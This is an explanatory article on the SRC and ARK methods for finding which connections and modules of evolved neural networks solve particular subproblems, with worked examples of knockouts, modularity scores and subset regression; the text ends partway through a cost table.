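# Subset regression on network connectivity for finding the nodes and connections that solve a subproblem

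## What it means to locate a function in a network

Subsets regression on network connectivity (SRC) is a method for finding which parts of an artificial neural network perform which parts of its task. Velez and Clune (2016) presented it in *Identifying Core Functional Networks and Functional Modules within Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper at a conference on evolutionary computation. An automated search determines the wiring of the networks they study, and nothing in the finished network labels what each part does. Even when a network scores perfectly on a task, it may be unclear where in the network each part of the task is performed.

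The labels have a practical use. In *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, Velez and Clune (2017) tried to stop networks from losing an old skill while learning a new one. This loss happens when the same nodes and connections hold information about both skills, so checking a remedy requires knowing where each skill's information is.

### Nodes, connections and fitness

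An artificial neural network consists of nodes and the connections between them. Each node has an activation, which is just a number. A connection carries one node's activation to another node and multiplies it on the way by a weight, a number that belongs to that connection. The receiving node adds up everything that arrives, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and turns the total into its own activation. In the networks of Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, the rule is

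$$y_j = \tanh\Big(\lambda\big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,y_i + b_j\big)\Big)$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation of node $j$, the $y_i$ are the activations of the nodes that feed it, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from $i$ to $j$, and $b_j$ is the bias. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The constant $\lambda$, set to 20, makes the function so steep that a node works almost like a switch. For example, suppose a node has bias 0 and two incoming connections with weights 2 and −1. If both input nodes are at 1, the total is 1 and the node goes to almost exactly 1. If the first input drops to −1, the total is −3 and the node goes to −1.

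Fitness is the network's score on its whole task, for example the share of test patterns it gets right.

An evolutionary algorithm uses that score to find a network. Miikkulainen (2026) describes the general loop in *The Basics*: start with a population of random solutions, score each one, let the best become parents, vary the offspring and repeat. Clune and colleagues ran it with 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. To pick a parent, their algorithm draws two networks at random and favors the better one. Each copy of a parent then has a 20 percent chance of gaining a connection and a 20 percent chance of losing one, and its weights and biases sometimes move up or down a step. The algorithm needs only the final score, whereas backpropagation, the usual way of training large networks, needs the correct output for every input. The loop rewards a tidy layout only if the experimenter adds a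 reward for one.

### The retina task

The task that Clune and colleagues used most comes from work by Kashtan and Alon in 2005 and is small enough to understand completely. The network's eight inputs are like the pixels of a tiny retina, four on the left and four on the right. Each pixel is on or off, so there are 256 possible patterns. Certain patterns on the left half count as an "object", and a slightly different list applies to the right half. The network's single output should be positive only when both halves contain an object. Fitness is the share of the 256 patterns for which the output is correct.

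A subproblem is a part of the task that can be scored separately. The retina task has two subproblems, which are deciding whether there is an object on the left and whether there is one on the right. Fitness depends only on the combined answer, so it doesn't measure either subproblem directly.

A network can answer nearly every pattern correctly without having one node whose activation gives the left answer on all 256 patterns and another that gives the right answer. Clune and colleagues looked for such pairs. When they selected networks for performance alone, none of their 50 runs produced a pair, even though the median network answered 98 percent of patterns correctly. When they also penalised connections, 39 percent of runs produced one. The comparison is a little unfair to the first group, because a network that errs on 2 percent of patterns could have nodes that come very close to each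 answer. The left answer might also be spread over several nodes, none of which matches it alone, and reading activations one node at a time would miss it.

### Knockouts, and the two questions they answer

The alternative is to interfere with the network. In a knockout, the experimenter removes or silences a node or connection and looks at what changes. Neuroscientists call this a lesion, and machine-learning researchers usually call it an ablation.

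Knockouts can test whether part of a network is necessary or sufficient for a function, and *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) defines both terms in a way that applies to any network. A part is necessary if knocking out only that part lowers performance, and sufficient if performance holds up after knocking out everything else. Even in a network of three nodes, a part can meet one definition without meeting the other.

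Suppose nodes A and B are duplicates, each with activation 1 when there is an object on the left and 0 when there isn't. Both feed the output node C, which should report the same thing. C could compute "A or B", for example with the formula $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-A-B)$ from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others alone. It could instead compute "A and B" with $\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1)$. With both inputs intact, the two versions of C behave identically. Silencing a node means setting its activation to 0.

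| C computes | Silence A, keep B | Silence B, keep A | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | C still correct | C still correct | sufficient, not necessary |
| A and B | C stuck at 0 | C stuck at 0 | necessary, not sufficient |

C stays in place throughout, because without it there is no output to score. In the "or" version, someone who tests nodes one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters, even though the pair does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use a similar pair of circuits in *How to use and interpret activation patching* to warn that neither property implies the other.

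*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the difference by taking the damage from removing two nodes together and subtracting the damage from removing each one alone, all measured against the intact network. If half the test patterns have an object on the left, an output stuck at 0 is wrong half the time. In the "or" version, the single removals do no damage and the double removal does ½, which gives +½. In the "and" version, every removal does ½, which gives ½ − ½ − ½ = −½. A positive value means that each node can compensate for the loss of the other. A negative value means that the first removal has already done most of the damage.

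Silencing a node means choosing a value to freeze it at, and that choice can change which nodes look necessary. If A is frozen at 1 instead of 0, the results swap. In the "or" version C gets stuck at 1, so A now looks necessary, while in the "and" version C follows B, so A looks dispensable. Zero is the common choice, but *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) notes that critics have called it arbitrary, because a node may never have taken that value during training. In the retina networks, a node that is off sits near −1, so zero doesn't mean "off". Another option is the node's average activation over the data, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled.

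The third complication is that a part can be necessary in the full network but unnecessary in a smaller one that computes the same function. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy circuit that has two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes. The circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of the six nodes are at 1.

- Node 1 copies $x_2$.
- Nodes 2 and 3 both copy $x_1$.
- Nodes 4 and 5 are both 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.
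- Node 6 is always 0.

The duplicates cancel, and the output equals $x_2$. Removing any one of the first five nodes makes the output wrong for some input, so testing them one at a time would classify all five as necessary. Yet node 1 alone gives the right output, and so do nodes 2 and 4 together without node 1. "Necessary" therefore means necessary when everything else stays in place, and other sufficient sets may share no nodes with the smallest one.

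Brain researchers faced the same problem. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how the field once used lesions to test whether a region was necessary for a function, and activity during a task to test whether it was sufficient. Researchers hoped the two tests together would show where each function was located. Evidence of what biologists call degeneracy, where different systems can produce the same behaviour, then led to the suggestion that "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for any behaviour.

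Some cases are much clearer. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a published 148-neuron circuit for walking in a simulation based on the wiring of a nervous system. The circuit was sufficient for walking, but none of its subsets of 146 or 147 neurons was, and removing any one of its three interneurons (the cells between input and output) destroyed the walking. It was also the only circuit of its size they found when they limited the loss of performance to 0.05. When they doubled that limit to 0.10, other circuits of 148 or 149 neurons passed too. A claim that part of a network is sufficient is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task and the acceptable error.

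### Two kinds of modularity

If the left and right subproblems each had their own part of the network, most of these difficulties would be smaller. People call such a network modular, but the word covers two properties, which Béna and Goodman (2025) separate in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. Structural modularity means that the network has clusters of nodes with many connections inside each cluster and few between clusters. Functional modularity means that different parts of the network carry out distinct functions, such as solving one subproblem each. One sign of functional modularity is that damage to one module leaves the others working, which a knockout can check.

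Structural modularity is far easier to measure, because the wiring diagram is all one needs. The standard measure is the Q-score. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why simply counting the connections between groups won't do: put every node into a single group and the count is zero, a perfect score for a division that says nothing. What matters is whether there are fewer connections between groups than chance would produce, or equivalently more within them. For any number of groups, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) gives a formula that one can write as

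$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{c_i = c_j}\Big(A_{ij}-\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\Big)$$

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes $i$ and $j$ that share a group. In the simplest case, where connections have no direction or weight:

- $A_{ij}$ is 1 if a connection joins $i$ and $j$, and 0 if none does.
- $k_i$ is the degree of node $i$, the number of connections it has.
- $m$ is the number of connections in the whole network.
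- $k_i k_j/2m$ is the number of connections one would expect between $i$ and $j$ if chance placed them and every node kept its degree.
- $c_i$ is the group of node $i$, so the condition under the sum leaves out every pair that straddles two groups.

Take six nodes in two triangles, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, *e*, *f*, with one extra connection from *c* to *d*. There are seven connections, so $2m = 14$. Nodes *c* and *d* have degree 3 and the other four have degree 2. Treat each triangle as a group. Inside a triangle the $A_{ij}$ add up to 6, because the sum counts each of its three connections in both directions. The degrees in a triangle add up to 7, so the expected amount is 7 × 7 / 14 = 3.5. Each triangle has a surplus of 2.5, and

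$$Q = \frac{2.5+2.5}{14} \approx 0.36$$

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) gives a formula by which the maximum Q for two groups of equal size is 0.5, so 0.36 is fairly high. Q depends on both the network and how it is divided. If *a* and *b* form one group and the other four nodes form another, Q falls to about 0.12, and if all six nodes are in one group, it is exactly 0. Researchers therefore report the Q of the best division they can find, usually with an approximate search, because checking every division of a large network would take too long.

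### Why a high Q does not show what a cluster does

The formula for Q uses connections, degrees and group labels, but not activations or the task. The "or" and "and" versions of the three-node network have the same wiring and so the same Q, though A plays opposite roles in them. Versions of Q that include the strength of each connection still leave out what the nodes compute.

High Q can also have causes unrelated to any division of labour. Clune and colleagues found that a penalty on connections raised the median Q on the retina task from 0.18 to 0.42, which fits the idea that the networks were separating left from right. But the penalty also raised Q, though not as far, on a task with no such halves, where the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on. Some of the clustering therefore comes from the penalty on connections alone. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular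 Structures in Protein Networks* argues similarly that a non-random structure in cells can be a by-product of other processes and have no function of its own.

Even on the retina task, the clusters often did not match the subproblems. The best division put the left and right inputs into different clusters in 56 percent of the runs with a connection penalty, and in none of the runs without one. This check shows only which cluster an input belongs to, not what the nodes further in do with it. Béna and Goodman also found a loose match between wiring and function when they varied the wiring on purpose, with only weak specialization in networks whose Q was above 0.4.

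Q also counts idle connections, because a connection that could be removed without changing the output on any input adds as much to $A_{ij}$ and $k_i$ as one on which every answer depends. Enough idle connections in the right places will create clusters in the diagram or obscure clusters that perform a function, so Velez and Clune compute Q after SRC has removed the idle parts.

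## The 2016 method: regression over subsets of connections

SRC takes its search from an old problem in statistics, which is to find which few of many measured variables are enough to explain an outcome. Furnival and Wilson's *Regressions by Leaps and Bounds* (1974) describes two reasons for doing this. One is to identify the factors that matter in a process. The other is to make predictions, since an equation with every variable is often unstable and some variables are expensive to measure. SRC is meant for the first purpose, and this affects how much its answers should be trusted.

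### Best-subset regression

Linear regression predicts a response $y$ from $p$ predictors $x_1, \dots, x_p$ with the formula

$$\hat y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction and the $\beta$s are coefficients that the method estimates from data. In each record of the data, the prediction misses the true response by some amount. Squaring these misses and adding them up gives the residual sum of squares (RSS), and the method picks the coefficients that make the RSS as small as possible.

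Each predictor can be in the formula or out of it, so there are $2^p$ candidate models, counting the one with no predictors. Best-subset regression looks for the best of them. Suppose a forester wants to predict the volume of timber in a tree from its diameter, height and age. There are eight candidates, and the RSS might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Predictors in the model | RSS |
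|---|---|
| none | 100 |
| diameter | 20 |
| height | 45 |
| age | 60 |
| diameter, height | 6 |
| diameter, age | 18 |
| height, age | 40 |
| diameter, height, age | 5.5 |

Adding a predictor can't raise the RSS, because the fit could give the new predictor a coefficient of zero. The full model therefore always has the lowest RSS, and the forester can't use RSS alone to decide when to stop adding predictors. But Furnival and Wilson point out that most of the usual criteria rank models of the same size in the same order as RSS, so the forester can find the best model of each size first (diameter, then diameter and height, then all three) and choose the size afterwards. One way is to set a limit on the error and take the smallest model within it. The choice then depends on the limit as well as on the trees, since a limit of 10 gives diameter and height while a limit of 5.8 gives all three.

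### The cost of trying every subset

Fitting a model for every subset of three predictors is easy, but each additional predictor doubles the number of models. There are about a million models with 20 predictors and about a billion with 30.

One way Furnival and Wilson reduced the arithmetic for each regression was to arrange the models in a tree. At each branching, one branch includes the next predictor and the other drops it, so a model can reuse most of the arithmetic already done for the model above it. If only the RSS is needed, this takes fewer than six multiplications and divisions per model. The IBM computer they had in mind did about two million of these operations a minute, and they put the practical limit for five minutes of computing at about 20 predictors.

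They also found a way to skip models, the "leaps and bounds" of their title, which works because removing predictors can't lower the RSS. In the timber example, suppose the forester is looking for the best single predictor and already knows that diameter has an RSS of 20. Height and age together have an RSS of 40, so neither one alone can have an RSS below 40, and the forester doesn't need to fit either. According to Furnival and Wilson, this cuts the number of operations by several orders of magnitude.

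It doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, write the problem for a given size $k$ as

$$\min_{\beta}\ \tfrac12\lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\beta\rVert_0\le k$$

The first part is half the RSS, where the table $X$ contains all the records of the predictors. The second part allows at most $k$ nonzero coefficients. This constraint makes the problem NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in time polynomial in $p$ unless P = NP. The `leaps` package for the statistics language R, a widely used program based on leaps and bounds, becomes impractical at about 30 predictors.

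Bertsimas and colleagues got much further by using a general-purpose integer solver. Each predictor gets a switch $z_i$ that is either 0 or 1, and at most $k$ switches may be on. The constraint $-Mz_i \le \beta_i \le Mz_i$, for some large number $M$, forces a predictor's coefficient to zero when its switch is off. The solver tracks the best model so far and a lower bound on the error of any model. When that model's error equals the bound, the solver has proved the model optimal. On medical data with 64 predictors, which allow about $10^{19}$ subsets, the solver took between 2 and 346 seconds to reach the best model that any of the tested methods found, provided it started from a quick approximate solution. Proving optimality took longer. With thousands of records and hundreds of predictors, the method could find the best subset and prove it optimal in minutes. *Extended Comparisons of Best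 Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) likewise describes problems with hundreds and even thousands of predictors as tractable.

### Correlated predictors

Subset regression can also be unstable when two predictors carry nearly the same information. The best subset usually includes only one of them, and a small change in the data can change which one, no matter how fast the solver is.

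Bertsimas and colleagues explain why by comparing best-subset regression with the lasso, a popular method that penalises the total size of the coefficients instead of their number. The lasso shrinks every coefficient and tends to keep many small ones among correlated predictors. Best-subset regression includes a predictor without shrinking its coefficient, "thereby draining the effect of its correlated surrogates". In their simulations, ten of the 100 predictors mattered. As the correlation between neighbouring predictors rose, the lasso kept more predictors, while the best-subset models stayed smaller and mostly predicted better.

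The same behaviour can mislead someone who wants to know which predictor is responsible. For example, suppose that in 100 records the response and two predictors, A and B, are always 1 or −1, and that A matches the response in 95 records and B in 94. With one predictor and no constant, the RSS is 19 for A and about 22.6 for B, so the best subset of size one is {A}. If someone then corrects two of A's values, so that A matches in only 93 records, its RSS rises to about 26 and the best subset becomes {B}. The chosen model's RSS rises only from 19 to about 22.6, but the old and new subsets have no predictor in common. This wouldn't matter to a forecaster, but a researcher who had announced that A was the cause would have to withdraw the claim, even though B was almost as good as A before the correction.

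### Connections as predictors

In their 2017 paper, Velez and Clune briefly describe what SRC finds and returns, and refer readers to the 2016 paper for a fuller discussion of functional modules. The step-by-step procedure they give is for ARK, which is based on SRC and works through the network one node at a time. SRC's full name, "subsets regression on network connectivity", suggests that it also works node by node. The response would be the node's activation, the predictors would be the signals arriving on its incoming connections, and each input shown to the network would supply one record. The smallest adequate subset would then be the smallest set of connections that still reproduces the node's activation.

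It is unclear from the name and the 2017 account whether SRC estimates new weights for each subset, as ordinary regression would, or keeps the network's existing weights, as ARK does. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a node of the kind used in the retina networks has bias 0 and incoming connections from nodes A, B and C, with weights 2, 2 and 1. All activations are 1 or −1. A and B are always equal, while C varies independently of them, so there are four equally common cases. The node's total input is 4A + C, which always has the same sign as A, so its activation always equals A. The table gives the RSS over the four cases.

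| Connections kept | RSS with new weights | RSS with original weights |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 |
| C only | 4 | 8 |
| A only, or B only | 0 | 0 |
| any two, or all three | 0 | 0 |

In both versions, one connection is enough, the connection from C is idle, and A and B are tied. A search that must return one smallest set has to break the tie. If it keeps A, it will next examine the connections into A and leave out whatever feeds only B. Unlike the forester's data, the activations of a trained network contain no measurement error, and on the retina task a researcher can show the network all 256 possible inputs. Repeating the search on the same record would give the same answer if it always broke ties the same way. On larger tasks, though, the record covers only a sample of inputs, and a different sample could change which of two similar connections the search keeps.

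The row for C shows that, with its original weight, C alone is worse than no connection at all, because it drives the node strongly in the wrong direction half the time. Adding a connection can therefore raise the error, which never happens in ordinary regression. The argument behind leaps and bounds then fails, so a search that keeps the original weights can't use that shortcut, and ARK tries every combination.

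Fitting new weights would cause a different problem. Suppose a fourth node always agrees with A but has a connection of weight −1 to the node being predicted. Regression could change that weight to 1 and reproduce the node's behaviour perfectly from this connection alone, even though the connection works against that behaviour in the actual network. Regression with new weights finds inputs that contain enough information to predict the node, whereas keeping the original weights finds connections that are enough to drive it, which is closer to what a knockout measures.

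Searching node by node keeps the cost down. The largest retina network that Clune and colleagues allowed has 8 inputs, then layers of 8, 4 and 2 nodes, and one output, with connections only between neighbouring layers. That makes 106 connections, which have about $8\times10^{31}$ subsets. But no node has more than eight incoming connections, and trying every subset at every node takes only

$$8\times2^8 + 4\times2^8 + 2\times2^4 + 1\times2^2 = 3{,}108$$

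trials. The cost still doubles with each additional connection into a node, so a node with 30 of them would need about a billion trials by itself. What matters for the running time is how many connections the busiest node receives, and a large network can be cheap to search if its wiring is sparse.

The drawback of this saving is that the search is designed to preserve each node's activation, whether or not the output depends on it. A connection may change a node's activation on only a few inputs, for which the network would produce the right output without it. A search over the whole network could drop that connection, but a strict local search would keep it. If the search tolerates some error, small errors at several nodes can combine into a wrong output. The reduced network therefore needs to be tested separately on the full task.

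### What SRC returns

The main result is a subnetwork with at least the fitness of the original, which Velez and Clune call a core functional network (CFN). Its fitness can be higher than the original's because some of the removed connections may have been harmful. The CFN is sufficient for the task, but its parts need not be necessary in the original network, as the tie between A and B shows.

SRC also returns functional modules, the groups of nodes and connections that encode particular subproblems. For the retina task, these would ideally be a left module and a right module that meet near the output.

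The last result is a functional modularity score, which is Q computed on the CFN. It can be higher or lower than the Q of the original network. In the earlier example of two triangles, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, *e*, *f*, joined by a connection from *c* to *d*, Q was about 0.36. If the joining connection is idle, SRC removes it and Q rises to 0.5. If the idle connections are instead the ones from *a* to *b* and from *e* to *f*, Q for the same two groups falls to 0.30, because part of the original clustering came from idle connections. The score improves on the original Q because every connection it counts has passed a test of function. However, it doesn't measure which subproblem each connection serves, so a high score has to be interpreted together with the modules.

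To check the modules, Velez and Clune knocked out one connection at a time, first with SRC and then again with ARK. If a connection belongs to the left module, removing it should lower the score on the left subproblem and leave the score on the right one unchanged. The search is for a sufficient set of connections, while the knockout tests whether each member is necessary. The result also depends on the network. In the original network of the example, removing the connection from A has no effect, because the connection from B can replace it. In a CFN that has already lost the connection from B, the same removal disables the node. A successful check on the CFN therefore confirms the labels within the reduced network, but doesn't rule out backups in the original.

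### How researchers found subproblems before SRC

*Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) distinguishes two ways of evolving modular networks. Some researchers build separate modules for separate parts of the problem, so they know from the start which module does what and don't need a method like SRC. Others only encourage modularity in general, for example with a penalty on connections, and then it is "not always obvious which module solves which subproblem". The retina networks of Clune and colleagues are of this second kind.

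The two tests from 2013 checked whether the division with the highest Q separated the left inputs from the right ones, and whether some pair of nodes answered the two subproblems perfectly. Many networks evolved with the connection penalty passed each test, while none evolved without it passed either. Differences this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the inputs and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the pairs).

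The tests are good evidence that the penalty changed how the networks divided the task. They are much less informative about any single network, because the input test doesn't measure what the nodes compute and the node test counts a near miss as a failure. A node that matches the answer perfectly shows where the answer is available, but not which connections produced it. A search through subsets of connections can find those connections, and it measures error on a continuous scale.

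Clune and colleagues also had indirect evidence from switching networks between two tasks with the same subproblems. They took networks that perfectly detected whether there were objects on both sides and evolved them to detect whether there was an object on either side. Networks evolved with the connection penalty adapted in a median of 3 generations, against 65 for the others. In the reverse direction, the medians were 12 and 222.5. All the networks were perfect at their original task, so differences in starting performance don't explain the gap. The result fits the idea that the penalised networks already had separate left and right answers and only had to recombine them. But those networks also had fewer connections, and smaller networks may simply be easier to adapt through evolution.

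Results on other tasks were similar. In one, networks had to compute five "exclusive or" functions, each of which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Networks evolved with the penalty formed separate modules for these functions in nearly every run, while networks evolved without it almost never did. Later work used the same kind of measure. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) reports the percentage of subproblems that evolved networks solve, which was again higher when connections were penalized.

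The "exclusive or" task is also much easier to trace than the retina task, because each of its five functions has its own output, which is the obvious node to start a backward search from. The retina network has a single output that combines the left and right answers, so tracing back from it finds the connections for the whole task without separating the two sides. A perfect left node and a perfect right node would be natural starting points, but most of the networks in the 2013 experiments didn't have them.

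## The 2017 method: Activation Record Knockout step by step

The networks that Velez and Clune analysed in 2017 have one output for each subproblem, unlike the retina network. Each network controls a simulated forager that has to learn which foods are safe in summer and which in winter. One output node gives the summer decision and the other the winter decision, and an output above 0 means "eat". Activation Record Knockout (ARK) starts at one of these outputs and works back towards the inputs. For each node it reaches, it finds the smallest set of incoming connections that nearly reproduces the node's activation.

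### From the output back to the inputs

Before the search starts, the experimenter runs the trained network on a series of test inputs and stores every node's activation for each input in the activation record. The foraging networks normally adjust their weights during a run, so Velez and Clune turned learning off for this one. Every activation in the record therefore comes from the same weights.

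The search for the summer part then goes like this:

1. Take the summer output as the current node.
2. List every possible set of its incoming connections. A node with $p$ incoming connections has $2^p$ of them, from the full set down to the empty one.
3. For each set, knock out the connections that are not in it and recompute the node's activation for every input in the record.
4. Measure how far the recomputed activations are from the original ones. This gives one error score per set.
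5. Keep the smallest set whose error is no higher than the error threshold, and delete the node's other incoming connections.
6. Go to the nodes that the kept connections come from and repeat, until there are no nodes left to examine.

The search is breadth-first, so it examines all the nodes one step back from the output before those two steps back. It ends at the input nodes, which have no incoming connections. If no kept connection leads back to a node, the search never reaches it, and the result excludes it.

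Step 3 uses the same kind of rule as the retina networks: add up the weighted inputs and the bias, then apply a steep function. Here the function is

$$\phi(x)=\frac{2}{1+e^{-32x}}-1$$

which is the same as $\tanh(16x)$. Knocking out a connection means leaving its term out of the sum. The bias stays in. The activations that feed the node are already in the record, so ARK only has to recompute one node at a time.

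The error score in step 4 is the standard error of regression (SER):

$$\text{SER}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs in the record, $y_i$ is the node's original activation for input $i$, and $\hat y_i$ is its activation after the knockout. ARK divides by $n$ because it estimates no coefficients. Statisticians usually divide by a smaller number to account for coefficients estimated from the same data.

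Activations lie between −1 and 1, so the SER can't exceed 2. If a node works like a switch and a knockout flips it on a fraction $f$ of the inputs, the error is 2 on those inputs and 0 on the rest, so the SER is $2\sqrt f$. Flipping the node on 1 percent of the inputs gives an SER of 0.2, flipping it on 12 percent gives 0.69, and flipping it on half gives 1.41.

Velez and Clune illustrate the search with a threshold of 0.70, which by this formula allows a node to flip on about one input in eight. Their summer output receives connections from nodes 21 and 22, and the search keeps both. At node 21 the smallest acceptable set of connections is empty, so that branch ends. From node 22 the search moves back to node 12, where it drops the connections from nodes 2 and 7 and follows the rest.

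### One node in full

This example uses a node with no bias and three inputs, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, whose weights are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Each input is either 1 or −1, so there are eight input patterns. The table shows the four in which $x_1$ is 1. The other four are the same with every sign reversed, so they produce errors of the same size.

| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Total input | Original activation | Keep only $x_1$ | Keep only $x_2$ | Keep only $x_3$ | Keep none |
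|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.92 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 1, −1, −1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.92 | 0 |

The connection from $x_1$ outweighs the other two together, so the node always has the sign of $x_1$. In the last row, where the other two contributions are both negative, the total is still 0.4 and $\phi(0.4)$ is 0.99999.

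If only $x_2$ stays, the node is right half the time and off by 2 the other half. The average squared error is 2 and the SER is $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. With only $x_3$, the total is just 0.1 or −0.1, which isn't quite enough to push the node all the way to 1 or −1. The errors are 0.08 and 1.92, and the SER is about 1.36. With no connections at all, the node sits at 0 and is off by 1 every time, so the SER is 1. Here are all eight sets:

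| Connections kept | Size | SER | Within 0.70? | Within 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 3 | 0 | yes | yes |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 2 | 0.000003 | yes | yes |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 2 | 0.000003 | yes | yes |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.000003 | yes | yes |
| none | 0 | 1.00 | no | yes |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 1.36 | no | no |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 2 | 1.41 | no | no |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1.41 | no | no |

At a threshold of 0.70, four sets pass and the smallest is $\{x_1\}$, so ARK drops the other two connections, which is clearly the right answer. At 1.0 the empty set also passes, because its SER is just under 1. ARK compares passing sets only by size, so it chooses the empty set, even though that set carries no information and $\{x_1\}$ is almost perfect.

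The choice is the same for every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99, so this node is about as easy a case as there is for the method. If the weights were closer together, each input would matter on some patterns, and the chosen set would change gradually as the threshold rose. In their description of ARK, Velez and Clune give no rule for choosing between two sets of the same size that both pass. Choosing the one with the lower SER would be natural, but that doesn't break the tie when two inputs are exact duplicates.

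### Nodes that act as a constant

When the threshold is low, choosing the empty set instead means that the node's activation barely depends on its incoming connections. Suppose a node has a bias of 1 and its incoming connections are too weak to pull its total below, say, 0.5, so its activation is 1 for every input. Knocking out all of its connections leaves the bias, which still gives an activation of 1, so the empty set has an SER of almost exactly 0.

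Such a node passes no information about the input to the nodes after it. It adds a fixed amount to their totals, as their own biases do, so Velez and Clune call it a bias node. It may still be needed. If it sends a constant 1 through a weight of −0.5, the next node needs 0.5 more from its other inputs to switch on, and deleting the connection would remove that requirement. ARK keeps the outgoing connection and drops everything leading into the bias node.

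At a threshold as high as 0.70, however, an empty set only suggests that a node is constant. A node might be at 1 on 90 of 100 inputs and at −1 on the other ten, with a bias that holds it at 1 when it receives no signal. The SER of the empty set is then $2\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.63, which is below the threshold, so ARK would treat the node as constant. But the network might have to do something unusual on those ten inputs.

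Velez and Clune separately check the variance of each node's activation, which is the average squared distance from its mean. They count a node as a bias node if the variance is below $10^{-9}$. Node 21 in their example passes this check. The node with ten exceptions has a variance of 0.36, so it would fail. The results of the two tests can also differ in the other direction. If a node has no bias of its own and receives a steady signal from another constant node, its variance is 0, but its activation falls to 0 without that signal, so ARK keeps the connection at a low threshold.

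### Setting the threshold

ARK removes too little to make the network easier to read if the threshold is too low, and it removes necessary connections if the threshold is too high. Velez and Clune therefore choose the threshold based on fitness. They start just above 0, extract the whole reduced network, measure its fitness, raise the threshold by 0.01 and repeat. When fitness starts to fall, they go back to the last threshold before the fall.

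The loop can't start with a threshold of exactly 0. Even with every connection in place, rounding leaves a tiny difference between the recomputed activation and the original, so the full set of connections could fail the test.

Raising the threshold takes little computation, since the SERs don't depend on it. A program can compute and store each node's table once, then repeat only the selection and the fitness test. For the node with weights 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the first step, to 0.01, removes two connections, and the third stays until the threshold reaches 1.0. If that node were the summer output, the empty set would leave it at 0, and since eating requires an output above 0, the forager would never eat in summer. Fitness would drop, so the loop would settle on 0.99.

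The fitness test ties the local search to the task, but it compares the reduced network only with the original, so it preserves no more skill than the original had. Suppose a network has never learned the summer foods and gets half of them wrong. A summer output stuck at 0 would also get half of them wrong, so ARK could delete everything behind that output without reducing fitness. A small summer subnetwork may therefore mean that the network solves summer efficiently or that it doesn't solve it at all, and the original network's summer score is needed to tell which.

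Fitness also doesn't necessarily fall steadily as the threshold rises, because it depends on how errors at many nodes combine. A threshold past the first drop might restore the lost fitness with fewer connections, but the loop stops before reaching it.

### From two subnetworks to three modules

The search from the summer output gives the summer functional subnetwork. A second search, from the winter output, gives the winter one. Laying one over the other sorts the connections into three groups. If $S$ and $W$ are the two sets of connections, then

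- the summer module is $S\setminus W$, the connections found only in the summer search;
- the winter module is $W\setminus S$, those found only in the winter search;
- the common module is $S\cap W$, those found in both.

All of them together, $S\cup W$, make up the CFN.

Suppose the summer and winter searches both keep a connection from input $x_1$ to a node $h$. The summer search also keeps a connection from $h$ to the summer output, and the winter search keeps one from $h$ to the winter output. The connection into $h$ then belongs to the common module, and the two out of $h$ belong to the summer and winter modules. Because the labels apply to connections, a node like $h$ can have connections in all three modules.

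The table of SERs for a node is the same whichever output the search started from, because the record and the threshold are the same. If both searches reach $h$, they therefore keep the same connections into $h$ and into every node upstream of it. This means the CFN can have a common part near the inputs that branches into two separate modules, but it can't have separate modules near the inputs that merge into a common part.

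A network might be built in that second way. For example, $h$ might follow $x_1$ in summer and $x_2$ in winter, with both outputs reading their answer from $h$. The connection from $x_1$ would then matter only in summer and the one from $x_2$ only in winter, yet ARK would label both as common. Knocking out each connection separately would reveal the mistake, because removing the one from $x_1$ would lower the summer score but not the winter score. This is a good reason for Velez and Clune's separate check of the labels, even though the search already used knockouts.

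### The cost of testing every set

The foraging networks have layers of 5, 12, 8, 6 and 2 nodes. If every node receives a connection from every node in the layer before, there are 60 + 96 + 48 + 12 = 216 connections. Searching node by node takes this many tests:

| Layer | Nodes | Connections into each | Sets to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| second | 12 | 5 | 12 × 2⁵ = 384 |
| third | 8 | 12 | 8 × 2¹² = 32,768 |
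| fourth | 6 | 8 | 6 × 2⁸ = 1,536 |
| output | 2 | 6 | 2 × 2⁶ = 128 |
| **total** | 28 | | **34,816** |

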